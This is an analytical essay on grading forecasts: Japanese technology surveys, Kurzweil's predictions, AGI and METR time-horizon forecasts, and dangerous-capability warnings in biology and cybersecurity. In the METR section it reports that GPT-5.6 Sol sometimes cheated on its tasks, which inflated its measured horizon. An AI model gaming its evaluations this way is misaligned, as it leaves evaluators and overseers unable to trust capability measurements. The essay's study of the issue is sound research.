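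Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth" and may reflect shared misconceptions. They call scores based on other forecasts a "silver standard" and want to use them alongside questions that resolve soon. In one of their proposed tournaments, each team writes explanations to persuade the other. Once the outcomes are known, an explanation earns credit only if it made the other team's forecasts more accurate. A lone forecaster with a good argument could then gain by sharing it instead of hiding it.

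Early questions can also help show who is right, if the dissenter and the panel disagree about them. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that a warning sign will appear within a year and the panel gives 30%. If the sign appears, the evidence favours her view over the panel's by 8 to 3. But the panel may have been wrong about the sign and still be right about the disaster. Karger and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how quickly the link between early signs and distant outcomes weakens.

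An easier precaution is to ask each forecaster for two numbers, her own probability and her prediction of the panel's. The organisers can pay her for the prediction without pushing her to change her own probability, which stays on record, even where it differs from the panel's, for someone to score if the truth ever emerges. But they cannot reward her now for the care she puts into her own probability, which was the original reason for scoring forecasts against a panel.

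## Expert and institutional verdicts on AI capability forecasts

When forecasters predict that AI systems will be able to do a certain job by 2030, someone eventually has to decide whether the systems can. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that forecasts made ten or more years ahead are often too imprecise to judge. Panels have still graded thousands of old technology forecasts, and their results depended heavily on the grading rules.

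### Japan's technology surveys

Roughly every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked experts when particular technologies will arrive. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. Some move towards the majority, and the median year becomes the forecast. In 1994, Ono and Wedemeyer followed up an older Delphi survey, but Japan has the longest unbroken series to look back on.

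*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a 2009 review of the first five surveys, which ran from 1971 to 1992. Twelve expert panels graded each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. They graded about 70% of the topics as fully or partly realised. According to the Japanese original of the article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), the panels settled each grade by consensus, so the published grades don't show how often panel members disagreed.

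Most of that 70% was only partly realised. The category includes topics with several parts, some of which had come true, and topics that had come true on one reading but not on another. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), shows the grades that each survey's topics received a little under 20 years later:

| Survey | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
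|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey's success rate is 10% if only fully realised topics count, and 68% if partly realised ones count too. The share of fully realised topics fell in every survey, but the experts may not have got worse. From the third survey on, more of the topics concerned how widely people would use a technology, and the institute notes that such topics are hard to grade and are often graded as partly realised.

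These percentages do not measure whether the experts got the dates right. The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. The 2009 review counted a technology expected in 1985 as realised even if it arrived in 2005, and counted one expected in 2015 as not realised if it had not arrived by 2009, even though that forecast could still have been exactly right. Some technologies also came early. Yokoo reports that, about 20 years after each survey, 20 to 30% of the topics experts had expected after the review date were already at least partly realised.

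One of these early arrivals was AI technology that imitates the brain's thought processes. Experts in the 1992 survey expected it to arrive in 2017, and in 2009 a panel judged that it had partly arrived. That was three years before a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom in AI. The survey worded this topic so loosely that a panel could have given the same grade to very different technologies.

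The reviewers judged other topics strictly. The 1987 survey forecast that by 2001 people would read electronic newspapers broadcast by satellite or ground transmitters and scrambled to protect subscriptions. The reviewers marked this as unrealised for lack of demand, although by 2009 many people were reading newspapers on the internet. A panel that gave more weight to the general idea than to the delivery method could have called it partly realised.

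*未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a later review also by the Institute for Future Engineering, covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports. They sent the topics they could not settle to a network of experts in an online questionnaire, and people with experience of earlier surveys made the final decisions. If a topic's definition was unclear but it had come true to some extent, the written rule was to grade it as partly realised. About 70% of the topics were again graded as fully or partly realised.

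This rule makes the grading more consistent, but it gives forecasters credit for vague wording. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasts are too vague to interpret with confidence, and 48 of the other 80 came true. If the evaluator counts the vague ones as partly realised, the success rate is 68%. If she leaves them out, it is 60%, and if she counts them as failures, it is 48%. It would be fairest to report the 60% and add that another 20 forecasts were too vague to grade.

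Panels that consider dates tend to be less generous. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists graded the list and judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both good and timely. The results varied widely between fields, so forecasters' overall scores depend partly on which fields they cover.

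### Grading Ray Kurzweil

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described what technology would be like in 2009 and 2019. He later judged that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 had been correct. To check his accuracy, Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's claims about 2009 into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, also graded them.

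In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the overall results. The table counts "weakly true" as true:

| Judges | Year predicted | True | False | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 94% | 6% | |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
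| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score, but the gap has other causes too. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the two men had divided the text into predictions differently. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil therefore gets one of two right if the halves are counted separately, but none if they are counted as a single prediction.

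The effect on a score can be large. Suppose every prediction has three parts, each with an independent 70% chance of coming true. An evaluator who grades each part separately will find that 70% are correct. If she grades whole predictions, she will find that $0.7^3$, or 34%, are correct when all three parts must be right, and 78% when two are enough. Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* gives Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, well below what any of Armstrong's groups found.

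The 34 volunteers agreed only moderately. With "true" as 1 and "false" as 5, the standard deviation of their grades for a prediction averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half said "true" and half "false". They were unanimous about only five predictions, all of which they judged false, including one that phone calls would routinely show three-dimensional images. They disagreed most about the claim that computing would be so widespread that a student without a computer would rarely have a problem. The answer depends on what "rarely" means, and perhaps on which country's students a volunteer had in mind. An evaluator should report such splits, because an average grade of 3 can mean that nobody could decide or that half the judges were sure the prediction was true and half were sure it was false.

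Armstrong told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019, because the Covid pandemic had changed it by the time they graded the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 and became true for a while in 2020, for reasons unrelated to his view of technology.

Armstrong argued that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody knows what chance would be here. To estimate it, an evaluator would need to know what other people expected in 1999. One reader of the post bought the book in high school when it came out and remembered noting in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. His notes would be a useful but incomplete baseline, because part of a forecaster's skill is thinking of things worth predicting, and the reader only had to agree or disagree.

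### Predicting a fact and predicting a verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts on a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose answer depends on a later assessment. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did.

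The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

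The institute's heading that experts expect AGI "by 2050" leaves out the condition. An expert with these median views would give about a 40% chance ($0.8 \times 0.5$) of a majority by 2050, and a 60% chance by 2065.

The heading also treats the panel's agreement as the same thing as AGI. A forecaster answering this question has to predict how people will judge AI as well as what AI will be able to do. Let $q$ be her probability that AGI will exist by some date, $a$ the chance that a majority will say it exists when it does not, and $b$ the chance that they will fail to say so when it does. By the earlier formula for an imperfect assessor, she should answer

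$$a + (1-a-b)q.$$

| Forecaster | Chance that AGI exists | Majority wrongly says yes | Majority wrongly says no | Correct answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 15% | 43% |

The two give almost the same answer but differ considerably on AI, where the first predicts a slightly slow panel and the second predicts an excitable one.

If most panellists agree in 2050 that AGI exists, the experts' median date for the vote will have been right. The vote will be good evidence that AI systems have become very capable, since well-informed people do not agree on that without good reason. But it won't show when a system first met the definition. Nobody is likely to test one in every non-physical occupation, so the panellists would have to judge from the jobs they know about. If they take five years to be convinced, a forecaster who expects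 AGI in 2045 should answer 2050, and anyone who reads her answer as a date for AGI will place it five years too late.

The panellists might not be voting on the same thing. A note to the institute's article gives a different definition, which requires AI to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher for each task but does not require success in every occupation, so a system could meet one definition and not the other.

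It is also unclear who will vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey, so by 2050 the panel may have entirely different members or no longer exist. A forecaster then has to guess how a hypothetical group would vote.

Anyone can settle a question about a verdict by counting votes. If the question were whether AGI will exist by 2050, forecasters might still be arguing about the answer in 2060. The institute could learn more from the votes by asking panellists every year whether AGI already exists. If the share answering yes rose from 5% to 60% within a year, that would suggest that a new system had persuaded them, whereas a slow rise over 15 years would suggest that their standards differed.

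Confusing a verdict with a fact has already caused a mistake in reporting LEAP's results. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* describes the mistake, which involved a question that asked forecasters to predict other people's verdicts. The blogger titotal published an analysis of it, and the institute revised both its report and its post. Answers to such questions are easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI progress will be moderate by her own standards, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. If the institute asks what share of the panel will say "rapid", she should answer 25%. It would be wrong to report this as a 25% chance of rapid progress, because she thinks there is no chance of it.

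### Forecasters who grade themselves

Many organisations let forecasters grade their own forecasts because nobody else knows the details. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, lists this as a caveat to its own forecasting record. Self-grading can be generous, as with Kurzweil's 94%, but it can also be harsh. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast, when asked again, found their own forecasts too optimistic, and many were disillusioned with the whole project.

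*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, published in April 2025, also overestimated the speed of progress, according to two of its authors. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

At a pace of 65%, AI progresses as far in ten months as it did in six and a half months of the scenario. An evaluator can compute this figure for one measure by dividing the actual progress by the predicted progress, but the result depends on how she measures progress. Suppose a scenario predicts that the longest task an AI model can complete will grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, doubling every three months, and it actually grows to 6 hours. The task length grew by 5 of the predicted 15 hours,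 or 33%, but by 2.6 of the predicted 4 doublings, or 65%. The second figure makes more sense here because the scenario reached 6 hours after 7.8 months, which is 65% of a year.

The assessor must then combine the measures, and the result depends on how she does it. If three measures progressed at 40%, 60% and 140% of the predicted pace, their mean is 80% and their median is 60%. The result also depends on which measures have numerical predictions in the scenario. If most of them are coding benchmarks, the average will mainly reflect progress in coding.

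Grading claims without numbers takes judgment. *AI 2027* predicted, for example, that specialised coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions in 2025. A programmer whose working day had changed completely might call that true, while an economist who saw no change in employment or output might call it false. The authors know best what they meant, but they have the most to gain from a generous reading. One check would be to have outside judges grade a random sample of these claims without seeing the authors' grades, as Armstrong did with all of Kurzweil's predictions.

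A small change in the estimated pace can move later dates considerably. *AI 2027* depicts an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, such an AI would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive after 31 months, around November 2027. Both dates assume that the pace stays constant, which it may not. If the pace averaged 65% over the first 9 months and 75% over the first 15, it averaged 90% over the last six of those months.

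Some of the group's later forecasts will be even harder to grade. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to judge which option it would have taken. The original model also relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When METR revises its results, both the evidence behind such a forecast and the evidence for grading it can change.

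### When the measure changes

METR gives AI models tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

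Even a measurement of an unchanged AI model can be revised later. METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a new set of tasks, raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20%. A forecast that Opus 4.5 would reach 5 hours was therefore wrong by the first estimate and right by the second. It would be wrong again if the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 estimate by more than about 6%, and the full 20% would lower it to 4 hours 16 minutes.

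METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 varied far more because the model sometimes cheated on its tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Counting it as failure must give the lowest figure, counting it as success must give the highest, and leaving out those runs should give one in between.

Suppose that before these results, a forecaster gave an 80% chance that Sol would reach 16 hours:

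| METR's figure | Did Sol reach 16 hours? | Brier score of an 80% forecast | Brier score of a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 71 hours | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Over 270 hours | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |

A rival who said 30% does better under the lowest figure, and she does better under the other two. Neither forecaster was necessarily thinking about cheating at the time.

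The figures differ so much because horizons are very sensitive to success rates on long tasks. Suppose the success rate on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{0.85}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. (The exponent sets how quickly success falls with length, and 0.85 is an illustrative value.) On a 16-hour task, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would then succeed 43% of the time, one with 71 hours 78%, and one with 270 hours 92%. Going from 78% to 92% on these tasks nearly quadruples the horizon. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the evidence may well show that a model has passed 16 hours without showing whether its horizon is 71 hours or 270.

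The right way to count cheating depends on what the forecast was for. A company that wants to know how much work it can hand over to a model should count cheating as failure, since it did not get the work it asked for. That may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Leaving out the runs where it cheated is fair only if it was about as likely to succeed honestly on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it mostly cheated when it was stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of useful ability, though it shows what the score would be if nobody had noticed the cheating.

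A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by specifying in advance the task set, the success rate and how cheating will be treated. If METR later replaces the task set, an evaluator should still score old forecasts on the old set where she can. Otherwise, she can measure the earlier and later models on the new set and score the predicted growth rather than the predicted level. A change that raises every horizon by 10% would then not affect the score.

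### The panel's time-horizon forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

On 8 May METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute correctly describes this as already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' median predictions. But the question asks for the highest value by the end of the year, so the answer will be at least 3.1 hours unless METR revises the result. The public's median is already too low. The experts' median of 3.4 hours will be exactly right only if the record rises by just 10% in the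 rest of the year, after doubling in the three weeks since the survey opened.

Simple extrapolation offers a baseline. The survey opened about 8.4 months before the end of the year. If horizons double every $D$ months, the record should be $1.5 \times 2^{8.4/D}$ hours:

| Forecast | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 1.5 hours |
| Median member of the public | 8.4 months | 3.0 hours |
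| Median expert | 7.1 months | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 6.9 months | 3.5 hours |
| Trend for 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute's estimate | 4.2 months | 6.0 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 2.9 months | 11.2 hours |

The doubling time for each of the three groups is implied by its forecast. The experts and superforecasters predicted almost exactly what the long-run trend would give. They may not have calculated it that way, but anyone could have matched them by extending the old growth rate.

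The two faster trends will look better if the record keeps rising, but an evaluator should be careful about using them as baselines. The UK AI Security Institute published its 4.2-month figure for the 80% horizon in May, after most of the survey period. The trend since 2024 comes from METR's January report, so forecasters could have used it, but it is for the 50% horizon. Before the year ends, the evaluator should pick a trend that was available in April.

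The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen the Mythos result. Answers from those days were easier to get right and belong in a separate group.

The June results for GPT-5.6 Sol could also change the verdict. On the illustrative curve above, an 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so Sol's 80% horizon would be 2.2 hours, 14 hours or more than 50 hours, depending on how the cheating is counted. At 2.2 hours, Mythos would keep the record and the experts' forecast would still be close, but at either of the higher figures, the forecast would have been far too low less than two months after the survey opened.

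The panel also predicted when a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The median expert expected it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Taken together with their forecasts for 2026, the experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2030 would mean a doubling time of nearly three years, compared with about seven months for 2026. (The two medians may come from different people, so no single expert need believe this.)

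If horizons double every 4.2 months from Mythos's 3.1 hours in May 2026, a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours around the end of October 2026, or by late February 2027 if they double every 7 months. The experts' forecast could therefore be proved wrong years early. But on the same illustrative curve, that model would have a 50% horizon of about 41 hours, well beyond the range METR considers reliable. METR may need a longer set of tasks to confirm the result, and new tasks could change the estimate, as they did for Opus 4.5.

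## Warnings of dangerous AI capabilities and later evaluations

An AI model that can finish a long programming job by itself may also be able to break into a company's network. AI developers therefore test new models for dangerous abilities, and several have said they will apply stronger safeguards when models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. An early warning about AI is a test result or forecast suggesting that a model may be near one of these thresholds. In 2024, The Decoder reported that OpenAI called the system it was building for biology a "tripwire". If a model trips it, someone should investigate further.

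The most direct way to check a warning about a dangerous AI capability would be to see whether the capability causes harm, but few people would want to wait for that. OpenAI has said that it is not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

An evaluator would learn very little by waiting, because the harm is so rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI models reached certain levels of skill. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% every year and another says 1.5%. A year without such an epidemic favours the first by a factor of $0.997/0.985$,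 or about 1.01, so it would take about 190 such years to favour the first by 10 to 1.

Quiet years could also mean that the safeguards worked. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On those figures, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, and the evaluator would face the same problem as with a famine that aid averted.

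Evaluators test a model's dangerous abilities rather than observe the harm itself. They can check whether the model answers questions that experts find hard, whether it helps a beginner write a workable plan, and whether the beginner can then carry out that plan in a laboratory. The laboratory test is the closest to the harm, but also the slowest and most expensive.

### Warnings about biology

"Uplift" is the improvement people get from using a model, compared with using the internet alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested biology experts and students and found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research of that period and judged much of it speculative or weak in its methods.

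By June 2025 OpenAI was more worried. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was mainly concerned that such models would help people with little scientific training. In July it released ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, treated it as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

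The July rating is weak evidence that the June forecast was right, even though the two agree. OpenAI made both judgments, and the second was a decision to be careful. A company that expects its next model to be dangerous will naturally treat it as dangerous when it arrives.

### The laboratory trial

The best test of the 2025 warnings so far comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did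 not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

How far the trial counts against the warnings depends on the people, the models, the tasks and the number of successes. Some readers may conclude that it refutes them, reasoning that companies warned their models could help novices make biological weapons, and that novices given those models in the trial did no better than novices without them.

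The participants were fairly similar to the people the warnings were about. Most were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting bad advice and asking the right follow-up questions, or about novices who are good at using AI. Participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

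The models in the trial match the warnings less closely. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39. However, participants had Claude Opus 4 from the start, and Anthropic had placed that model under stricter safeguards partly because of uplift in its own trials. The trial is therefore a fair test of at least one warning that a company had acted on, but it cannot test warnings about models released in 2026.

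Active Site made the tasks easier than they would be in real life by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting people attempt the steps separately. But it also made them harder by requiring participants to work alone and stop after eight weeks, when a determined person could take longer or find a partner.

The small number of successes is the biggest weakness. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it. A short calculation shows how strongly the result counts against different claims. Nine people succeeded. If the models made no difference, each of them had about an even chance of being in the AI group, and the probability that exactly four were is 24%. If the models doubled the success rate, each had a 67% chance of being in that group, and the probability of exactly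 four falls to 10%. The result is then about 2.5 times as likely if the models had no effect:

| Claim about the models | How strongly the trial favours "no effect" over the claim |
|---|---|
| They double the success rate | about 2.5 to 1 |
| They triple it | about 6.5 to 1 |
| They multiply it by five | about 33 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought that doubling and no effect were equally likely should still give doubling a 29% chance. A claim of a fivefold improvement is much harder to defend.

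Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group ($P = 0.059$). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps are not independent, since anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

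The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times as successful in the laboratory. It does not show that the models gave no help, or that treating them as High was a mistake, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be absent.

### Different tests, different verdicts

Models from the same period helped people much more with tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology questions and programming tasks. They report that people with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is probably a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies, because they describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one set of tasks as the most extreme case. An odds ratio of 4.16 would still raise accuracy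 from 10% to 32%, or from 30% to 64%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found something similar for planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Their success alone does not show that the model was responsible, since more than half of Active Site's internet-only group managed to grow cells.

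| What novices did | Success or accuracy with AI, relative to internet only |
|---|---|
| Answered questions and did computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times, probably as odds |
| Wrote a feasible plan (AISI) | almost 5 times |
| Completed the three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 times |
| Completed a typical laboratory task, estimated afterwards (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times |

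The 2025 warnings would be judged correct against the first two rows but premature against the third. The laboratory result should count for more, because even a good plan causes harm only if someone carries it out. But plans also matter if hands-on skill is easier to get than knowledge, for example by hiring a technician.

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But tacit knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA, and that 2026 models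 were more accurate.

If bad advice held the novices back, the trial partly measured a fault that newer models have to a lesser degree. Only another trial could show whether better advice leads to more success in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), published the same day, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but they don't test what a novice can do with a model's help.

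### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the result of the trial, 77 people predicted it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
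| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. Virologists were furthest away, greatly overestimating how many beginners would succeed. But virologists also implied the smallest effect of AI relative to the baseline, and their ratio of 1.3 nearly matches the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks with their statistical model. Virologists therefore come closest if the evaluator scores uplift instead of success rates. The trial is too small to show which group forecast uplift best, because all three implied ratios lie inside its interval. Parry and colleagues also describe the differences between the groups as noisy.

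The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they would raise the estimate to 0.7%. They treated the trial as relevant but far from decisive, which seems right because the step it tested is several stages away from an actual attack.

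The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, or about five to six people in a group of 77. A trial of the same size could therefore show that all the forecasters in this range were wrong, but it could hardly show which of them were more accurate.

### A condition that arrived early

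In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, one of the conditions that raised the experts' estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% was AI matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

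The forecast of the date was wrong by at least five years. The two risk estimates are harder to judge. If a forecaster gives the condition a probability $c$, her overall estimate must be an average of her estimates with and without it:

$$0.3\% = c \times 1.5\% + (1-c) \times x.$$

Since $x$, the risk without the condition, cannot be negative, $c$ is at most 20%. Her low overall estimate therefore depended partly on her belief that AI would take years to get this good. (The published figures are medians, so they need not fit together this way for any one expert.) Once o3 matched the virologists, she could not consistently keep both numbers. She should have moved towards 1.5%, or decided that passing the test mattered less than she had thought.

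The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey answered after o3's result and still gave a median of 0.3%, even though their question covered a wider range of disasters. This suggests caution about conditional forecasts, though it does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, because these forecasters were a different group. People who imagine an AI that matches top virologists may picture a more dangerous world than the one in which that AI arrives, where the laboratories, beginners and failed experiments are the same as before.

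Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Someone who heard about only one of these mistakes would call them complacent or alarmist, depending on which it was.

### "Cannot rule out"

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, the top level in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had this ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)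 described the evidence as preliminary and said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the threshold.

Nobody can give the first statement a Brier score, even though it looks like a successful forecast. "Cannot rule out" means only that the probability is above some level that OpenAI did not state. Given the September verdict, the statement gets a terrible score of 0.90 if the reader takes it to mean 5%, and a score of 0.01 if she takes it to mean 90%. The statement would also have remained true if OpenAI had later found that Astra fell short, because OpenAI could not have ruled the ability out on 7 August.

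It makes more sense to judge the statement as a decision to take precautions. Let $k$ be the cost of the precautions, $L$ the harm to expect from a Critical model without them, and $s$ the share of that harm they prevent. If the probability that the model is Critical is $p$, the precautions are worth taking when

$$p > \frac{k}{sL}.$$

The rule for famine warnings counted a response as a loss only if it was needless, but here the precautions delay the company whether or not the model is dangerous. If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the precautions, and they prevent 80% of it, OpenAI should act at any probability above 2.5%. As with famine, most warnings issued near that probability would be false alarms, but issuing them would still be justified.

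The company may have reason to set a higher threshold, because it bears the losses from a delay while much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on others. If it counted only a tenth of that harm, its threshold in the example would rise from 2.5% to 25%. An evaluator should therefore check whose losses the company counted.

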